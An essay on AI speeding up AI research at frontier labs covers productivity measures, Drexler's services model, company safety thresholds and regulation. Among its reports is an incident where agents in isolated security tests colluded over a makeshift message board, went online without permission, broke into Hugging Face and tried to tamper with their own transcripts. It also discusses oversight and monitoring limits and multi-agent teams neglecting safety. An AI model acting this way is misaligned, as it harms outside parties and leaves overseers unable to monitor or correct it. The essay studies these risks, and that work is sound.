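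The 80 percent figure is fairly reliable and may be too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from other programs. The eightfold increase is a much weaker guide to productivity. Anthropic warns that it almost certainly overstates the gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Together, the two figures are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its engineers now mostly direct and review. If Claude wrote exactly 80 percent of eight times as much code, the other fifth would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Either Claude's real share is well above 80 percent or other programs produce much of the rest.

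People also use more code when it is easier to write. If coding took half of researchers' time and each project needed as much code as before, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold increase suggests that researchers now use more code for each project.

In a note for METR (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa describes two situations that would fit the eightfold figure. In one, AI makes coding at least 23 times as fast but extra code is worth little, so researchers spend much of the time they save on other work. In the other, AI speeds up coding far less but extra code is worth a lot. Counting lines of code can't distinguish between the two situations. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

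In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI on the same kinds of projects. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that overall AI progress would double if AI made researchers' work about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress this way would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the fourfold one it observed, or about fortyfold. If Redwood Research's guess is closer, a real fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace of progress.

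### What Claude leads

Anthropic published its most direct measure of autonomy in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Favaro and Wright. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the measure as the proportion of the company's AI research and development that AI completes autonomously with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August, and Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" that share of the work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Presumably a project counts if a researcher sets the goal and checks the result, but not if the researcher has to keep redirecting Claude.

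A share like this can grow without AI replacing any human work. If researchers do 100 units of work, as before, and Claude adds 35 units that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26 percent of the total. Some of Claude's actual work is additional in this way. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Claude instead took over 26 percent of the existing work and people did the rest at their old speed, research could go at most about 1.35 times as fast. The rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months is therefore better evidence of growing autonomy than of a particular speed-up.

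Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic thinks this would normally have taken two or three days. However, another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, so the 76 percent depends partly on how well Claude detects the kinds of mistakes it makes.

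The agents now produce more than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. Anthropic has also found that human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before anyone can merge it. A test on past changes showed that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's chatbot site.

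The 26 percent figure could therefore mean that people supervise only at a high level because Claude no longer needs closer attention, or because they no longer have time to give it.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, OpenAI reached the goal on time.

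In January the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median member was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000 worth. Agents were then working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less in total than the humans. These figures measure effort, so an agent that works all night without making progress adds as much to them as one that solves the problem. They also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's six-to-one ratio, which covers interactive agents across the whole company.

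OpenAI's data on results are more useful. Agents became more successful from January to July at most levels of difficulty, but a human still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition of a research intern includes longer tasks than these. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever before, though they had much more computing power.

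OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases of research: deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing it and communicating the results. Use of the agents rose in every category between January and August, notably for technical help and monitoring training runs. One internal team stopped holding its regular help sessions for researchers as attendance fell. High-level planning made up very little of the text the agents produced. This share may understate their role in planning, because a decision about what to study may take one sentence while the code that follows takes thousands of lines. However, OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

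Google has published less about how its researchers work. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote from a METR report, Google says it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or generating research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". METR had privileged access for that report, and its *Progress Report* (2026) describes how its staff studied the most capable internal models at Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google's statement contains no number, and AlphaEvolve's savings in Gemini's training are much firmer evidence that AI is speeding up the company's own development.

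There is even less public evidence about Chinese developers. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that companies there are "very application oriented" and mainly want to use AI to make money. This is one person's impression from 2025, and it doesn't show how much of their research those companies have automated.

### Measuring the speed-up from outside

People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. In a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer to finish tasks with AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them faster. This suggests that staff polls need checking, though the trial is poor evidence about researchers using the models of 2026, because it tested early-2025 tools on developers who knew their projects well. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of how staff used the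 company's models, and recommended a bigger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that its data were unreliable. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their tasks without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. When a developer runs several agents at once, it is also hard to tell how long any one task took.

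METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each person eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot is a good measure of how much a newer model adds on one clear-cut task, but it doesn't show how much either group gained over working without AI, and a task with an exact score favours AI.

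The best evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks and took no payment but received free use of the company's models. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount.

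METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the 1.4 estimate misleading.

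*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain the acceleration. METR is much less certain about its estimate of AI's share. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling in the pace of improvement, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the additional help.

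| Evidence | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code count | Code merged per engineer in 2026 and in 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic's staff poll | Estimated output with Mythos Preview and with no AI | 4 times as much |
| METR's first trial | Developers with and without early-2025 AI tools | About 20% slower with AI |
| METR's pilot | People using Fable 5 and people using Opus 4.6, on one task | 1.8 times as fast |
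| METR's assessment | Anthropic's progress since October 2025 and before it | About 2 times as fast |

The smaller results don't necessarily contradict the larger ones, because writing code is only one part of research, and research labour is only one of the things that determine how fast models improve. A company could plausibly produce roughly eight times the code, somewhat less than four times the output and twice the progress. But inflated code counts, optimistic staff and a temporary jump in benchmark scores could easily produce a similar pattern.

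Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because the information could help other developers move faster. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep such information secret, but they also choose which conclusions the public sees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of an Anthropic report from August. The public version says that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gives a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but says the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Both versions are defensible, but the public one sounds much more certain.

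### Present practice and the five properties

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a released model that changes its own weights. The training code Claude writes helps produce its successors, which Anthropic's staff can use before customers get them, as they did with Mythos Preview. Claude presumably also writes parts of the scaffold it runs in, since it writes most of the company's code, but those changes go through the same review as any others. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and it says that Claude can't yet do this. Even that would not require a model to edit itself. Current practice on self-modification is very close to Drexler's picture, in which a development process builds and tests upgrades.

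The work is also spread over many sessions. By OpenAI's count, a growing number of its researchers have at least four agents running at once, including agents that other agents have started. At Anthropic, one copy of Claude may write a change and another may review it, with a person or an ordinary program connecting the two. This fits Drexler's claim that no single system has to contain the whole effort. But Drexler envisioned services with different specialties, and these agents are mostly copies of the same few models, so a reviewer may well share the blind spots of the model it reviews.

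AI companies differ most from what Drexler described in 2019 in how general their models are. Anthropic's staff use the same family of models to debug training runs, process contracts and close sales. OpenAI's researchers use their coding agents in every phase of research. Companies still use narrower search programs such as AlphaEvolve, but these also rely on language models for the creative part of the search. This fits Drexler's revised view that one general model can fill many specialised roles. It doesn't settle whether automating research requires general models, because these companies already have them and can use them in research for little more than the cost of running them.

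METR measures autonomy by the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, counted as the time a skilled person would need. Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR could then measure. The models may finish much sooner than a person would. A task of several days is still bounded, so it can fit Drexler's definition of a service. But the agents choose far more of their own steps than a translator or an architecture search does, and people seem to find this useful. Anthropic says its staff now supply the goal and no longer need to supply the method.

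People also still choose the goals. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's ability to decide what is worth working on, and when its agents succeeded at weak-to-strong supervision, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. None of this shows that agents have open-ended goals, though they don't always keep to their assignments. Chan and colleagues describe an incident where about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete security tests in isolation from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that agents can widen a bounded task on their own and that copies meant to work separately can start acting together, though it doesn't establish that they wanted anything beyond their tests.

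Drexler was largely right about how AI companies would organize automated research. They have sped up research with bounded assignments, fixed weights and human direction. He was much less right about which systems they would use, because general research agents carry out the assignments.

### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR estimated. They had invited 182 people, and the interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

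Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have seen the progress firsthand, but their employers have commercial reasons to encourage optimism.

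Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought that models would produce ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad. TasteVal has since provided some evidence that models can tell good ideas from bad on problems with a clear score.

Some answers touched on the dispute over generality. One professor pictured automated research as a huge search through all the settings that affect a model's performance, and saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. Such a search is closer to Drexler's early examples than to an AGI agent. A startup founder thought consistent ability across many fields would matter more, because a model could get stuck in the fields where it was weak.

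The interviewers didn't directly ask whether an intelligence explosion requires a general agent with its own goals. In follow-ups to one question, they could ask whether people had in mind language models, several systems or an entirely new approach, but Field and colleagues don't report how many people gave each answer. They defined an intelligence explosion as a process that eventually needs no human intervention, so the loop as a whole becomes autonomous, but it could still consist of many separate services. The sample wasn't random, and one researcher interpreted the interviews, with Claude sorting some of the answers into categories. The results are useful for understanding how researchers reason, but not for estimating what the whole field believes.

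Some newer forecasts are more confident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation from METR's assessment puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he adds that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks. Chan and 21 co-authors, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cite some tentative extrapolations in which AI completes research projects of several months by mid-2028.

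Their article is a joint argument rather than a survey, and some of them had already written about intelligence explosions. They calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They call this an automated workforce, but their argument, like the growth models, doesn't depend on whether that workforce consists of general agents.

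## What a loop without AGI agents would mean for safety and rules

If an intelligence explosion doesn't require AGI agents, it could start earlier than models centred on such agents imply. How much earlier depends on what else is missing. For example, if good research taste turns out to be the hardest thing to automate, the explosion would have to wait for that, and the date would be the same whether or not it also required AGI agents.

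If an intelligence explosion doesn't require AGI agents, banning them wouldn't be enough to prevent one. Governments could forbid systems that rewrite themselves or pursue open-ended goals, and every company could obey while its research kept speeding up. Such a ban might still be worthwhile because it would remove one danger of an explosion, which is that agents with open-ended goals may have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown.

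### Guiding research from outside the loop

Drexler argues that a loop of services would be easier to steer. He distinguishes between participating in automated research, guiding it and monitoring it. Participating, for example by approving each experiment, can cause delays. People guide research by setting objectives and judging results. They monitor it by watching where information and computing power go and what the new components can do, so that they can step in. Guidance and monitoring happen outside the loop, so Drexler concludes that people could keep both roles without slowing basic research.

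This works only while people can check results as fast as the loop produces them. Suppose a safety review takes two weeks. The reviewers can keep up if the company trains a new model every month, but if it trains one every week, it will have built two more models on top of a flawed one before anybody finds the flaw. The company could wait for each review, but that would slow the loop. Drexler expects AI to do much of the checking, which would help if people could trust the AI reviewers.

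Monitoring also uses computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent overhead. In the growth models, a fixed overhead like this slows research but doesn't stop it from accelerating.

Drexler's other reason for optimism is that basic AI research need not affect the outside world directly. A better optimiser changes how models train, and people can take their time over any product that uses it. The Hugging Face incident is a serious problem for this argument, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during internal tests. A program that searches for chip-level code has almost no way to do that, but a general research agent with computer access does. The advantage Drexler describes is therefore weaker for the systems companies use.

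### Independent checks and human decisions

Separate components also give developers more places to apply controls. Developers can limit what information a component receives, erase its memory after each job, or restore an earlier version. They can have several systems produce competing designs and others look for flaws. Drexler notes an argument that such checks would fail among classic AGI agents, because agents with the same knowledge and objectives might behave as a single agent. He expects diverse, task-focused services to be more independent of one another.

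Drexler thinks people can keep control of strategy too. Competition may force them to let AI guide missiles or trade shares, because slow decisions lose. Strategic planning takes longer, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. He points out that the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, even though the strategy allows for a very fast response. He expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

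An adviser could still manipulate the person who chooses. Drexler proposes training it on how well its advice works when people follow it, rather than on the overall results it brings about. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if a laboratory adopts it, and there is a 50 percent chance that it will. An adviser scored on overall results has an expected score of 5, which it can raise to 9 by persuading the laboratory until the chance reaches 90 percent. An adviser scored only on what happens if the laboratory adopts the plan has an expected score of 10 whatever the chance of adoption, so it gains nothing from persuasion. Drexler warns that competition may still favour manipulative advisers if developers earn more from advice that people like.

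### Drexler's own warnings

Drexler doesn't claim services would be safe. The same services that build a translator could build an autonomous, self-modifying agent, and he says such agents could threaten humanity's existence if people failed to direct or constrain them. Services could also help people who want to do harm. And a group of services might interact in ways that make it behave like an agent, without anyone intending it.

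He writes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". This makes it hard to write a rule that allows one and forbids the other. A company could start with a service that plans one experiment, then let it plan a month of experiments, then a year's, and no single extension would obviously create an AGI agent.

Drexler hopes that advanced services will help people solve the problem of controlling AGI agents before anyone builds one. This depends on people using the services for that purpose soon enough, and a very fast loop would give them less time to do so.

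### Pressure to take people out

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argued that competition would push people out of the loop. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on the way another AI carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Ngo expected the separate AI systems to merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them.

Drexler could reply that choosing from a short list takes almost no time, so removing the executive would gain the company very little. The choice also matters when the options involve different costs, benefits and risks that no formula can compare. But an executive who always takes the first option provides no real check. The dispute is largely about whether people can still tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

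AI companies' experience so far supports both of them. Staff have handed much of the coding and some of the review to models, as Ngo would expect, but they still set research priorities. That could change if models became better than people at choosing what to work on.

Ngo agreed that superintelligent services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a superintelligent agent. He still thought technical researchers should concentrate on agents, because cutting a 50 percent risk from agents by a tenth would remove 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 percent risk from services by nine tenths would remove only 4.5. These figures are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on how much harder it is to make agents safe.

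Chan and colleagues worry that people will lose the expertise they need for oversight as they do less of the research. A misaligned AI system (one with aims its developers didn't intend) could also "poison" its successors during development. They say nobody yet knows how to rely on AI systems for oversight, and that recent systems have become harder to oversee. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, the sort of record an outside monitor would use.

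Some dangers of an intelligence explosion would remain even if the AI were a set of perfectly obedient services with no goals of its own. A government or company could use much better AI to overpower its rivals, or to run an organisation without the many people who might refuse to cooperate. AI could also speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute vaccines.

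### Teams compared with single agents

Dividing work among components could make it safer, as Drexler expects, or it could leave nobody responsible for the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. In the two programming tasks, a project manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that couldn't message one another, and all nine ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models, typically running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

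In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to either miss the 95 percent target or exceed the budget.

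Teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The other programming task was a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on another task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave.

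Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' did. After the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the gap fell to about 4 points. This is good evidence but not proof, because they didn't assign the behaviours at random and used a Claude model to identify them in the transcripts. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

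Group chats and code reviews didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. The best solution was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to put one coder in charge of its safety, with permission to change anyone's code. In the sepsis task, this combination brought teams back to the level of single agents. In the news task, it nearly did so for every model except Opus 4.6, which still had a gap of 8 points. A similar combination worked best when teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals.

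These results bear on only part of Drexler's case. The reviewers were copies of the model they reviewed, whereas he wants independent systems. All the agents were cooperative, so the experiment doesn't show whether components would catch another that was hiding something. A single agent with bad intentions would have had nothing to stop it. The tasks also didn't involve AI research.

The results do count against the idea that bounded tasks are safe in themselves. Each coder stayed within its assignment, as Drexler wants a service to do, so often nobody checked the whole system. His model can include a service that checks it, but that service would have to understand the entire system and have authority over every part, so it would resemble the overseer that worried Ngo.

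### A scientist that doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose building advanced AI that isn't an agent. Unlike Drexler's services, which include task-focused agents, this "Scientist AI" would only explain observations and answer questions, and would state its uncertainty. They think this is safer because current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves.

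Bengio and his co-authors would use Scientist AI to help human researchers make faster progress, including in AI safety. They would also use it as a guardrail for agents that other people build. For example, it could judge whether an agent's proposed action is too dangerous to allow.

Scientist AI could make automated research safer, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. A company could ask it which experiment to run next, have an ordinary program run the experiment, then give Scientist AI the results and ask again. TasteVal has shown that one system can choose experiments while another carries them out. A model in such a loop is an agent in the everyday sense, even if it only answers questions. Its developers would need to show that it remains safe when a program automatically acts on its answers.

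### How companies define the danger point

AI companies publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. For AI research, they can set this threshold by what AI replaces, such as a researcher, or by how fast AI is improving. A collection of services could speed up research even though none of them could do a researcher's whole job. A threshold based on the speed of improvement would cover that collection, but one based on replacement might not.

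Anthropic (2026) has moved towards defining the automated-research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy by the speed of AI progress. In March 2025 the policy had separate thresholds for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. Later that month it rewrote the policy and set the threshold at compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April it clarified that AI capabilities as a whole must improve twice as fast to meet the threshold, and that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough. It listed no further change to this threshold in version 3.3, which took effect in May.

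METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that the company is close to its threshold. The estimate and the threshold aren't directly comparable, because they use different baselines and METR attributed only part of the increase to AI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses both kinds of definition. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if AI helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these definitions may change.

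*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI doesn't say what would make a research scientist superhuman. It also says that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. The lack of outside testing is the more serious problem, because a company with an interest in continuing would decide for itself whether it had reached the limit.

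Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers AI research, and Google may judge a model partly by how much AI has accelerated the company's own work. The 2025 version had one level for AI that substantially accelerates progress and another for AI that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. Under the April 2026 version, a model at a critical level needs deployment safeguards before release or high-risk internal use, but not before Google develops it further. This gap is significant because further development drives the loop.

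| Company | Defined by what AI replaces | Defined by speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Entry-level researchers, until February 2026 | Overall AI progress twice as fast |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | A superhuman research scientist | A new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months |
| Google, 2025 version | Any of its AI research teams | Progress substantially faster than in the past |

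Speed is the better definition if the loop doesn't need an AGI agent, but it gives a late warning. Chan and colleagues calculate from published estimates of r that full automation could make progress ten times as fast within about 18 months, if no other bottleneck appeared. Using the same figures, progress would be twice as fast after nine or ten months. If METR then began an assessment that took eleven weeks, as its assessment at Anthropic did, progress would be about 2.7 times as fast by the end. Tests of AI capabilities could give an earlier warning, so it makes sense to use them as well as speed.

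### What the laws leave out

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. These rules have not carried over the frameworks' thresholds for automated research very well. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure.

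In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, but none specifically for automated AI research, which OpenAI covers in its separate voluntary framework.

California's law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is a reasonable way to identify the largest models today, but better software lets developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. In a software-driven explosion, a threshold like this would cover a shrinking share of the most capable models.

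Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports on how much research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving, and how companies oversee their internal systems. Independent auditors could check the reports or work inside the companies. Governments could also limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in datacentres. None of these measures depends on whether one agent or many services do the research. Chan and colleagues recognise that governments could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

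In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it wanted to build an automated AI researcher and find ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop. A week later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This would add a check inside the loop, where Drexler thought people weren't needed.

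According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org, OpenAI has since called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit. This approach would work for any kind of AI research, but OpenAI has not yet said where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.
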